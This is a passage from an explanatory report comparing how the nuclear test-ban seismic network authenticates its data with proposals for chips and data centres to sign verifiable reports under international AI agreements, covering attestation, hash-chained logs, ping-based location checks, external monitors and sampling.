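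This does not prove that the host cheated. The sensor may have failed, or the rock on that path may absorb waves unusually well. Analysts can test the second explanation with past earthquakes from the same area. If A has always recorded them about four times as strongly as B, the rock does not explain the quiet record. Either way, the quiet record does not help the host, because the other three stations have already located the event and the false record draws attention to A.

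Faking an explosion on a rival's territory would be even harder. The false signals would have to appear at stations in several countries, each at the right time and with heights that agree. A timing error of one second at one station puts the source 8 kilometres nearer or farther than the other stations' data indicate.

Data from a seismic array can also be checked by comparing its sensors. *A New Look at the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (Aust, Asada and colleagues, 2008) reports that more than half of the primary seismic stations are arrays of 9 to 25 sensors spread over several kilometres. A wave travelling along the line between two sensors 4 kilometres apart reaches the far sensor half a second after the near one, or 20 samples later at 40 samples a second. A wave arriving at right angles to that line reaches both at once. Analysts use these delays to work out the direction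 of the source, so a false signal would need the right delay at every sensor. Where each sensor has its own signing device, the forger would also have to interfere with every one of them.

A false quiet record has a similar problem, because the ground is never still. Waves from distant earthquakes keep arriving, and other stations record the same ones. A substitute recording would have to include every earthquake that occurred in those minutes and none from any other time.

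This protection depends on how many stations recorded the event. Aust and colleagues report that more than ten seismic stations detected North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006. To hide the test, someone would have had to falsify data in several countries at once.

### Events too small to cross-check

If the explosion in the example were only about 1.3 magnitudes smaller, every wave would be a twentieth as high. Station A would still record 2 nanometres, just enough to detect, but the signal would be 0.5 nanometres at B and weaker still at C and D, too small to distinguish from the noise. Only A would detect the event, so if the host falsified A's record, data from the other stations in the example could not reveal it.

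Even when the network detects a small event, analysts have to distinguish it from many natural events of the same size and learn enough about it to identify it. Coxhead and Jepsen consider this the network's real limit.

The network's official detection limit is about 500 tonnes of TNT equivalent, according to a CTBTO (2026) statement of 6 February 2026. That is roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, and low enough to detect all six of North Korea's declared tests.

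The statement responded to questions about a much smaller event. The United States had accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test at Lop Nur, its old test site, on 22 June 2020. The Annapurna Express' *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* reported that a US official, Christopher Yeaw, cited a magnitude 2.75 signal from a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres away. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) identified the station as PS23, the array at Makanchi.

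On 17 February, CTBTO (2026) confirmed that the network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, and the coordinates it gave for them are nearly 60 kilometres from each other. Orda.kz's *Earthquake Recorded in Kazakhstan in 2020 May Have Been China's Nuclear Test* reported that the CTBTO did not have enough data to determine what the events were. China's embassy in Washington called the accusation "political manipulation".

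In their public statements, the two sides disagree about what the signals mean, not about whether anyone tampered with the station. Authentication worked here, but it does little to settle the dispute. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, lists three possibilities: a test was too small for the network to detect, the IDC missed it, or it never happened. Kitov searched for small events using cross-correlation, which compares new recordings with the waveforms of known events.

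A state can also make an explosion look smaller without tampering with a sensor. In a method called decoupling, it sets off the explosion in a big underground cavity, where the air absorbs part of the shock and weaker waves pass into the rock. Orda.kz mentions the suggestion that China did this in 2020. A state might also hide a nuclear test inside a large mining blast. In both cases, every station would correctly record and sign a misleading signal.

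These methods have limits, though how practical they are is disputed. A 2002 study by the US National Academy of Sciences, summarised by Aust and colleagues, found that decoupling gets much harder as the explosion gets bigger. A test hidden in a mining blast could have no more than about a tenth of the blast's total yield, and very large blasts are rare enough to attract attention. The study concluded that with the full network running, a state could not confidently hide an underground test of more than one or two kilotons.

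Data from states' own satellites and seismic stations can help with the smallest events. The United States has better monitoring than the CTBTO, but it may not always be able to use the results in diplomacy, according to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012). If a state cannot show its evidence, other states have to take its word, and signed data were supposed to remove that need.

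The detection limit may fall. The United States set off conventional explosives underground on 30 September 2026 to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026).

### Faults and insiders in Vienna

Station signatures protect the recordings, but the IDC's bulletins also depend on its software and its analysts' judgement. If a program fails to detect an event, or an insider removes one, all the recordings behind the bulletin still have valid signatures. Kitov has suggested that the IDC might have missed a real event in 2020, which could happen without any dishonesty.

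Having two people produce each bulletin, as Sandia recommended in 1996, makes it harder for one insider to omit an event. It protects less against a software fault, since both people would probably start from the same automatic list. The better remedy is for national data centres to process the raw recordings themselves.

Not all national data centres reprocess the recordings, although they take part in yearly exercises and compare their results, according to Coxhead and Jepsen. If only a few well-funded countries reprocess the recordings, the other states have to choose between trusting the International Data Centre in Vienna and trusting one of those countries.

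If the IDC lost or withheld a station's recording, most national data centres would not receive it either. They could see the gap but would need another copy of the recording to fill it. *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* left this single point of failure for deeper study.

Signatures make it much easier for other states to accept a copy of the data from the station or its host's national data centre, even if they distrust the host, because the station's signature will show whether anyone has changed the data. A back-up site could take over if the building in Vienna were lost, but it would miss the same events if it ran the same software on the same recordings.

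## How could AI chips and data centres sign reports about themselves?

Governments that agreed to limit AI would face much the same problem as the test-ban states, because the evidence would be in buildings that the other side owns and runs. A chip could sign reports about its own work, much as a digitiser signs ten seconds of ground-movement data. Companies already sell parts of the necessary technology, but nobody has built a complete system that rival states could rely on.

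### What an agreement might need to know

According to the *Summary* (2026) by MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, states would benefit from knowing where AI chips are, how operators use them, and what the AI systems trained on them can do. Signed reports from hardware help mainly with location and use. An agreement might require operators to report where their chips are, how many are running, how much computation each job used, and what kind of job it was, such as training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

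*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes how states might check such reports. It covers only jobs that use thousands of chips for several months, so smaller users could be left alone. The inspecting side would have to check that declared jobs are what the operator says they are, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre.

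A hidden chip sends no reports, so signatures can't help find it. To find hidden chips, Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. They would also draw on whistleblowers, staff interviews, national intelligence and satellite images.

### From a factory key to a signed report

A chip could produce a signed report in five steps:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own private key, which ordinary software cannot read, and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
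2. When the chip starts, a small program that nobody can change checks the signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on. This is called secure boot, and it stops the chip from loading altered software.
3. The chip computes hashes of the software and settings it has loaded.
4. The inspecting side sends a random number that it has never used before. The chip signs this number together with the hashes and the value of a counter that can only go up.
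5. The inspecting side checks the signature and certificate, confirms that the random number is the one it sent, and compares the hashes with those of approved software.

The signed statement is called an attestation. An operator cannot pass off last week's attestation as today's, because it contains last week's random number. The counter similarly protects reports that the chip sends without a request, since a repeated report has a counter value that the inspecting side has already received.

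Nvidia already offers much of this in Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for its data-centre chips. The chip signs measurements of its software and settings with a key whose certificate traces back to Nvidia. Daily or on demand, an Nvidia service compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia makes the chip, certifies its key, supplies the expected values and runs the check. Most customers can presumably accept that, but a rival government would have to trust one American company at every step.

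A pass does not show what job the chip is running. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for locating chips through mobile phone networks, points out that a pass does not show where the chip is either.

Baker and colleagues suggest that chips report on jobs by signing "workload certificates". A certificate might record that a particular model came from particular code and data, or that it produced a given piece of text. It could contain hashes of the code and data, so the operator would not have to reveal the code and data themselves to every reader. Developers released a limited open-source version in 2023. A full version would also have to identify models and data that an operator had deliberately disguised, which no one yet knows how to do.

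Attestation can also help count chips. If a data centre returns 1,000 valid replies to fresh random numbers, each signed with a different key, it has access to at least 1,000 chips. But it may have more, because an operator can disconnect some chips before the count.

### A log that exposes missing entries

An operator could hide one job by handing over genuine certificates for all the others. To prevent this, the chip can keep a log in which each entry includes the hash of the previous entry.

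The toy hash from earlier shows how this works. Suppose each entry has three numbers: the entry number, the size of the job in thousands of chip-hours, and the previous entry's hash. (A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour.) We get an entry's hash by multiplying each number by its position, adding the results, and taking the remainder after dividing by 33.

| Entry number | Job size | Previous hash | Sum | Hash |
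|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 + 8 + 0 = 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 20 | 9 | 2 + 40 + 27 = 69 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 + 12 + 9 = 24 | 24 |

The chip signs the last hash, 24, with the toy private key from the earlier examples, which gives the signature 18.

Suppose the operator deletes entry 2 because it is by far the largest job. Entry 3 still lists the previous hash as 3, but entry 1, which now comes just before it, has the hash 9. An inspector can see from this mismatch that something is missing between them.

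The operator could try to close the gap by renumbering entry 3 as entry 2 and changing its previous hash to 9. The sum is then 2 + 12 + 27 = 41, which leaves a hash of 8. The signature still gives 24, so the check fails. The operator cannot sign the new hash without the chip's private key.

The operator also cannot replace the deleted entry with a harmless one. If the operator claims the missing job had size 4, the inspector computes 2 + 8 + 27 = 37, which leaves 4 rather than the 3 recorded in the next entry. With a real hash function, nobody could feasibly find a false entry that fits. The gap shows that a job is missing and where it belongs in the sequence, but not how big it was, because the inspector cannot work backwards from the hash to the deleted job.

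Deleting the last entry is easier, because entries 1 and 2 still fit together. The inspector can catch this by requesting a fresh attestation from the chip that includes the counter and the latest hash. If the counter is at 3 but the log has only two entries, the log is incomplete.

The log also can't reveal a job that the chip never recorded, so the chip's software has to record every job, whatever the operator wants. Baker and colleagues think permanent secure boot may be able to ensure this, and they outline a possible design.

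### Timing a chip's reply

Chip location checks combine attestation with timing. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives four milliseconds after the number was sent is at most 600 kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre are about a third slower, which makes the realistic limit about 400 kilometres. Software can narrow the location by combining replies to several landmarks, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains.

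Converting time into distance is difficult, because network routes are indirect and the chip needs time to compute its signature. If the whole exchange takes one millisecond longer than expected, the chip appears about 100 kilometres farther away than it is.

Published accuracy figures for location checks vary. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the checks, gives a median of about 60 miles (roughly 100 kilometres) in *The Chip Security Act*. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate of 20 miles at best from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Such accuracy is usually enough to identify a country, but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart.

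These figures presumably assume that nobody is deliberately delaying the replies. An operator can add delay to make a chip seem farther from a landmark, but cannot make it seem closer. Suppose the permitted site is 1,500 kilometres from the nearest landmark, so a reply from there over fibre takes about 15 milliseconds. A smuggled chip 1,000 kilometres from that landmark could reply in about 10 milliseconds, and the smuggler could add the other five. If the landmark were 50 kilometres from the permitted site, the smuggled chip's reply would already be too late, and adding delay would not help. The checks are therefore strongest where landmarks are close to the permitted sites.

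Someone who copied a chip's private key could pass a location check, even one that uses a nearby landmark, by answering from another computer close to that landmark. A possible defence is to identify the chip by its tiny physical differences from other chips, not by a stored key alone. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) applies this kind of fingerprinting to location checks.

A criminal case from 2026 shows why timed signatures might be useful. US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. In the alleged scheme, described in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the smugglers set up dummy servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers for inspectors to find. A dummy has no private key, so it could not have signed a reply. If the smugglers had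 forwarded the random number to the real chips in China, a landmark near the dummies would have received the reply too late.

Avellar and Grunewald rate delay-based checks as highly effective, not invasive, and possible to introduce in about a year, although export authorities do not yet use them. The checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore use them for continuous monitoring, and send inspectors or request a video tour when something looks wrong. They warn that operators could stage the tour or generate it with AI.

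Other estimates are similar or slightly more cautious. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, rates ping-based tracking as highly feasible but estimates that it would take two to four years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Brass and Aarne's estimate that software-based checks with several dozen landmarks would cost less than a million dollars over several years. The paper considers those checks feasible soon, but says versions built into tamper-resistant hardware still need research.

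### Devices outside the chip

A chip that reports on itself has the same weakness as a station whose host controls the digitiser, because inspectors have to trust the equipment they want to check. Baker and colleagues therefore also propose separate monitoring devices that would record what goes into and out of the chips and sign the recordings.

A network tap reads a random sample of the data passing between chips, servers or racks. Analysts compare the sample with what the declared job should produce. An analogue sensor measures physical quantities such as power use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions.

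| Where the signing happens | What it observes | Who would build it | Who would inspect it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the AI chip | Code, data and results | The chip company and its factory | The inspecting side, by comparing chips with their disclosed design | The inspecting side may not trust the maker |
| On a network cable | Data passing between chips or servers | A supplier both sides accept, using a shared design | Both sides | Analysts cannot yet reliably confirm a job from its traffic |
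| On a power line | Electricity used | A supplier both sides accept, using a shared design | Both sides | It gives only an estimate of the computation |

Power readings help check whether declared jobs account for all the computation. A data centre with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the operator declares jobs totalling 600,000 chip-hours but the power meter indicates that every chip was busy all month, 120,000 chip-hours are unexplained. But if the power-based estimate is accurate only to within 5 percent, the operator could hide 36,000 chip-hours, the equivalent of 50 chips running all month.

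An operator could also pad a declared job so that it seems to need more chip-hours than it does. To catch this, analysts need to know how fast the job should run on that equipment, which Baker and colleagues also list as an open research problem.

The monitoring devices have to satisfy both sides. The operator worries that the devices could be used to steal trade secrets or sabotage the chips, while the inspecting side worries that the operator might tamper with them. Baker and colleagues suggest simple, open designs that both sides have examined and perhaps developed together. The operator could watch the devices being made, scan them, take random units apart, and keep them off the internet. The inspecting side could use suppliers it trusts, put the devices in tamper-evident cases, and regularly inspect a random sample.

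Both sides must also trust the computers that analyse the collected data. Baker and colleagues describe a small "trusted cluster" of machines that the inspecting side supplies and guards. The operator controls the room around them and checks that only the agreed information leaves it, whether with people or through cables.

Baker and colleagues trace the idea of trusted clusters partly to a 2023 paper by Shavit. They also cite that paper for the proposal to repeat random segments of a training job and compare the results.

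Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, put a separate device beside the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduced the design and was the first of three reports for ARIA, a British research funding agency. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the main components, a "guarantee processor" and a secure enclosure, which manufacturers could build into new equipment or add to existing equipment. The processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, this arrangement makes the processor easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure.

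Some versions would also block forbidden jobs. This might deter the use of hidden data centres, but whoever controlled the rules could shut down a rival's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

None of the proposals for monitoring jobs is ready for use between rival states. Baker and colleagues think states could probably evade both on-chip and external monitoring until research makes substantial progress. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but many of the answers are still only theoretical. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines several possible agreements. IAPS, a think tank whose researchers contributed to it, notes that it uses pessimistic assumptions to make its conclusions more robust. A related article in Lawfare concludes that checking compliance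 with AI agreements is possible but "not trivial".

The estimates are not fully independent of one another, because Aarne co-wrote both the cost estimate for location checks and the flexHEG reports, and contributed to Harack and colleagues' study. The field needs tests by people who would gain from showing that a design fails.

### Responding to broken hardware

Researchers with physical access have defeated some commercial secure hardware. A treaty would make such attacks more attractive, because a state has far more money than most researchers and can keep the chips in its own buildings.

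Baker and colleagues recommend putting security functions in a separate, simple part of the chip. Leading AI chips lack such a part. They also want chip companies to publish these designs and invite outside experts to attack them before production. Tamper-evident cameras could watch the chips after installation.

Better designs would mainly protect future chips. Companies can fix some flaws with a software update, but usually not flaws in the hardware. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023, and calculate that replacing that many at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. External devices would avoid much of this expense because engineers could add some of them to chips already in use. The plan also combines several kinds of evidence, so an operator who defeated the chip's security would still have to produce misleading power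 readings and keep the staff quiet.

### What exists in December 2026

The first working systems came from export control rather than any treaty. Nvidia's software uses attestation data and the delay in a chip's messages to Nvidia's servers to estimate which country the chip is in, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that a small team of security experts demonstrated ping-based location on Nvidia's H100 chip.

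On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence service. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that the service monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is less than 3 percent of the number Nvidia is estimated to have shipped in 2023 alone. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or what happens to companies that refuse. Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only on the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, which excludes the H100.

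The US Congress may soon require something similar through the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

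On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, endorsed adding the bill and two others on chip exports to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval needed. Congress has not yet passed the package.

The Chinese government opposes the measures, as Chow (2026) reported in July in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. According to The Decoder, China's cybersecurity agency had also asked Nvidia whether its chips contain backdoors that would give the United States access, and Nvidia denies that they do. Nvidia has published the source code for the part of the monitoring software that runs on customers' servers, but publishing code addresses only some of this suspicion, because outsiders still cannot inspect the chip's design.

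Even if the bill becomes law, it may not require chips to sign anything. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. Periodic audits at the customer's site would count as such a mechanism. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the audits would not have to be random or unannounced, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case were allegedly meant to fool this kind of inspection.

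## Which parts of the test-ban system would work for AI, and which would not?

The test-ban system's cryptography carries over to AI fairly well, but the sensing that makes its network hard to cheat does not. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper on geoengineering, compares several international agreements. Most rely on figures that states report themselves, which others then audit or inspect. The test ban is the exception because its network detects explosions directly, whatever a state declares. An AI agreement would mostly rely on checking declarations, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks states' accounts of their nuclear material under nuclear safeguards.

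The published comparisons of AI and arms control do not cover each part of the test-ban system separately, so the verdicts in this table are this report's own inferences from how the two systems work.

| Element | For AI | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Signing at the source | Carries over | A chip, or a device on its cable, can sign data as a digitiser does |
| Private keys held in hardware | Needs change | Operators would have huge numbers of devices to attack, in their own buildings |
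| Shared control of certificates | Needs change | Several states could approve certificates, but could not watch every chip get its key |
| Availability targets | Needs change | A 2 percent allowance could hide a large training run |
| Alarms on silence | Needs change | Single chips fail every day, so only silence across many chips means much |
| Data open to all states | Fails | Records of AI work contain commercial and military secrets |
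| Cross-checking by neighbours | Fails | No instrument abroad records what a data centre computes |

### Millions of chips instead of 321 stations

The security of a private key depends on the case that holds it. Baldwin (2016), in *Final Report for FY15 Spent Fuel Project Task 12*, set out requirements for trusting unattended instruments that measure spent nuclear fuel. If inspectors find signs that someone opened an instrument's case, they must reject everything it has sent since the last good inspection, even if the signatures are valid, because the key may have leaked. Under the same rule, one broken seal on an AI chip that inspectors check once a year could invalidate a year of reports.

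Baldwin also knew of no case of the IAEA accepting cameras as the protection against tampering for an unattended instrument. Cameras miss some surfaces, and someone can block their view or turn off the lights. This is a reason not to rely heavily on the cameras that Baker and colleagues suggest for watching AI chips.

The test-ban system's method of certifying keys would be hard to use for AI because there are so many chips. Observers can watch a test-ban station's token generate its key, but spending one minute on each of the nearly four million data-centre chips that Nvidia is estimated to have shipped in 2023 would take about 33 working years. It would be more practical for officers from several states to approve the factory equipment that creates the keys, and then to test chips at random.

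Random testing copes well with large numbers. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give the formula for sampled records, and it works equally well for chips. If a fraction *p* of them is false and inspectors check *k* at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a state has altered 4,000 chips out of four million, so *p* is 0.001. Checking 3,200 chips gives a 96 percent chance of finding an altered one. If the state has altered only 1,000, the chance falls to 55 percent. For a given number of checks, the chance depends almost entirely on the fraction of chips altered and hardly at all on the total number of chips. The formula also assumes that inspectors can demand any chip they choose and will recognise an altered one.

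The availability target would have to be much stricter for AI. A waveform station may fail to deliver 2 percent of its data. In a data centre with 200,000 chips, the same allowance would let 4,000 chips send no data all year, enough to run the kind of large job that Baker and colleagues want states to check.

A target of about 99.9 percent might be realistic. Cankaya and colleagues use Meta's experience training Llama 3 to estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, or 96 a day among 200,000 chips. If each failure silenced one chip for two days, about 190 would be silent at any time, which is 0.1 percent. An alarm for every silent chip would be useless, but a thousand chips falling silent together in one building would deserve the kind of attention that the five Russian stations received in 2019.

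### No signal crosses the border

A host country that falsifies a seismic record still has to explain why its neighbours' records differ. Neighbours have no such check on a data centre, though its heat and heavy power use show from outside that it exists and roughly how big it is. *Verification of Frontier AI* (United Nations, 2025) argues on these grounds that computing is easier to monitor than data or algorithms. But a data centre would look much the same from a satellite whether it was training a model, serving customers or analysing intelligence.

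In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found no obvious AI counterpart to environmental sampling, in which inspectors find particles scattered by uranium enrichment. This matters because inspectors who depend on declarations can miss whatever a state leaves out. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in buildings next to ones that the IAEA was inspecting, and the outside world learned how far the programme had got only after the Gulf War of 1991.

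The closest substitute for a seismometer in a neighbouring country is a record of where AI chips have gone. MIRI recommends tracking chips instead of data centres, because many data centres train no AI, while the chips pass through a supply chain with few suppliers. A chip register needs a body with the power to demand entries. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assessed 24 IAEA tools and rated hardware inventories low for feasibility because no such body exists. It gave the highest rating to a database of news, company announcements and shipping records, which researchers could start without anyone's permission. The database would be cheap, but it could only point inspectors towards a suspicious site.

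Inspectors could immediately start counting the chips in declared data centres and installing cameras to check that none leave, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost would be no higher than what states already accept for nuclear safeguards.

Salaries could make that estimate wrong. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, report that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A hundred inspectors, about as many as the chemical weapons agency has, would cost at least $50 million a year at industry rates. That is half of the roughly $100 million the CTBTO budgeted for all verification in 2020.

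### Running the computation again

Inspectors cannot learn what chips did by counting them. Here AI has one advantage over seismology, because a computer can repeat a calculation. That makes a training run less like a seismic signal and more like an air filter that a second laboratory can measure again, although none of the published comparisons draws that parallel.

As a toy example, suppose the model is a single number that starts at 2. Each training step multiplies it by 3, adds the next piece of data, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. With the data 3, 9, 4 and 2, the model becomes 9, then 3, then 13, then 8. The operator saves these values and gives the inspectors hashes of the values and the data before knowing which step they will check.

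The inspectors choose the third step. On a machine they trust, they use the saved value 3 and the declared data 4 to compute (3 × 3) + 4 = 13, which matches. If the operator had secretly trained on a 7 instead of the 4, the model would have become 16 and the check would have failed. The hashes prevent the operator from changing the saved values afterwards.

By the sampling formula, if 1 percent of the steps are false, repeating 300 randomly chosen steps gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. For its most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion. In a run of 10,000 equal steps, the check adds 3 percent to the computing. But if only one step were false, the check would miss it 97 percent of the time.

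*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a working version called AFTUNE, for customers who pay a company to adapt a model they are not allowed to see. The company records values at the boundaries between blocks of the model and sends the customer hashes of those values. The customer then picks a region of the computation, small enough for protected hardware to handle, and a protected part of a processor repeats it. Rival states would still have to agree on who makes that hardware.

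An honest repeat of a computation may not match the original exactly, because different chips, or the same chips doing the operations in a different order, round numbers differently. If inspectors tolerate small differences, a cheat can use that tolerance to avoid detection. The problem seems to be shrinking. Cankaya and colleagues report that a model already gives identical results when the hardware, software and batch size are the same, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that achieves this with little apparent loss of speed.

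Deliberate deception is harder to rule out. Baker and colleagues say that recognising code and data designed to pass a partial repeat is still an unsolved problem. Nobody has yet built the trusted clusters that would run the repeats. A repeat can also only test a job that the operator has declared. Undeclared jobs would have to show up in power readings, and in a large data centre the margin of error in those readings could hide thousands of chips.

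### Copying a factory's own readings

Private companies run most AI data centres, and a nuclear fuel plant is a closer precedent for these centres than a seismic station. The plant's operator weighs and counts its material for its own purposes, and inspectors want to use those readings without having to trust the operator.

Sandia National Laboratories and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, developed the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS) to solve this. A small box sits on the cable between the plant's sensor and the plant's computer. It copies the data passing through, adds the time and a packet number, signs and encrypts the copy, and sends it to the inspectors' computer. Thomas and Hymel (2016), in *AS41*, describe it as a complement to the inspectors' own instruments, useful when there is an anomaly to explain or another instrument fails.

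*Testing the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, by Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, lists the requirements set by both sides. The operator insisted that the EDAS box must never disturb the signal, even if the box lost power, and must give inspectors no way to send anything into the plant. The operator could also bypass the box at any time. The inspectors wanted a complete, byte-for-byte copy that nobody could alter without being detected.

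These demands conflict when a reading is garbled, because the box may only receive data and cannot signal the sensor to resend it. In theory, a P in a barcode might therefore reach the inspectors as a Q, but months of laboratory tests never produced such an error.

The field trial took place at Westinghouse's Springfields fuel plant in England, at a gate where cylinders of uranium hexafluoride enter and leave. One box copied data from the barcode scanner and another from the weighing scale. *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, by Thomas, Hymel and colleagues, reports that the boxes copied 698 barcode readings and 663 weights over nine months, and that all of them matched the plant's records. Euratom called the trial a full success, and the operator was satisfied that the boxes had not interfered with the plant.

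This is good evidence that the copying works and that a company will tolerate it, but much weaker evidence that EDAS would detect cheating, since the plant was cooperating and the published results mention no attempt at deception. The plant and the inspectors had also agreed to connect the second box after the scale's control unit rather than at the scale itself. If somebody had altered that unit, the plant's computer and the inspectors would have received the same false weight.

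*EDAS Technology and Commercialization* (Hymel and Thomas, 2016) describes three faults in the boxes. They lost the correct time whenever the power failed, could not detect an unplugged sensor cable, and needed a tamper-indicating case to protect their keys. A redesigned version addressed all three. Its parts cost about $370 a unit in batches of ten, and in December 2016 Sandia was still testing it and talking to possible manufacturers. The hardware was cheap, but more than nine years passed between the first draft of the agreement in June 2006 and the end of the trial.

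EDAS also handled very little data, as its two boxes together copied only about five readings a day. Even so, the developers warned that inspectors could combine the barcodes and weights to work out how much uranium the plant was processing, which an operator might consider sensitive. Inspectors could learn far more from an AI company's records.

### Fingerprints instead of open data

No AI company or defence ministry would open its models, code and data to every member state, as the test-ban network does with its recordings.

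Cankaya and colleagues propose giving inspectors only hashes, while the operator keeps the data. A device on every link between the data centre and the outside world would hash everything that passes. Its role would be roughly that of EDAS on a scale. Inspectors would later pick some hashes at random, and the operator would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility, where computers would check it without showing it to the inspectors.

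Neither side has to trust the other's equipment. A splitter on the optical fibre copies everything sent to the inspectors, so the operator can check that they receive only hashes. The demand to check outgoing data would have been familiar to Soviet negotiators from Sandia's seismic stations. The device also removes hidden messages from the technical parts of the traffic, an idea that Cankaya and colleagues trace partly to a 1984 paper by Simmons.

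They expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but nobody has built one. Their software simulation handled 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000, though they point to existing network equipment that works at that speed.

The largest gap is in the AI's own output. An operator could hide information in slight variations in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, an operator of a 200,000-chip cluster could use this method to get a stolen or undeclared one-terabyte model out of the building in under three days. The device also monitors only what enters and leaves, so it would not detect a secret job whose results stayed inside.

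The hashes could go to every member state, an extension Cankaya and colleagues do not discuss. Each state could then confirm that nobody had replaced a record, but it could not analyse the record the way a national data centre analyses a seismogram. It would have to trust the people who run the secure facility.

A proof that reveals only compliance would reduce that dependence. Suppose a chip counts the computing in a job on a scale from 0 to 10, the agreed limit is 8, and the true count is 6. The chip picks a secret random number, hashes it four times (10 − 6), and signs the result. It gives the signed result to both the operator and the inspector, but gives the secret only to the operator. The operator hashes the secret twice (8 − 6) and gives the output to the inspector, who hashes it twice more (10 − 8) and gets the number the chip signed. This proves that the count was no higher than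 8 without revealing whether it was 8, 6 or 1.

If the true count were 9, the chip would have hashed the secret only once. The operator would then need a number that produces the signed result when hashed twice, so they would have to find a number whose hash is the secret. Nobody can do that with a good hash function.

Zero-knowledge proofs are more general and can in principle prove almost any statement about a calculation without revealing the data. They usually take far more computing than the calculation itself, so they suit small claims like this one better than claims about a whole training run. They also cannot detect a chip that counts wrongly.

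Even narrow answers can reveal information when they are given every day. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that a series of signed totals could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that a rival could combine them with satellite images and data on hiring and power use. Better AI would make such inferences easier, including from data the rival stored years earlier. Daley wants designers to measure what each method leaks, and cites work that has done this for six limited tasks, but considers it still conjecture whether this would hold up against a state.

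### What a count leaves out

A correctly signed total shows how much computing took place but not its purpose. Radioactive gas can show whether a tremor was a nuclear test, but AI has no equivalent trace. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous instead of checking whether a substance is present.

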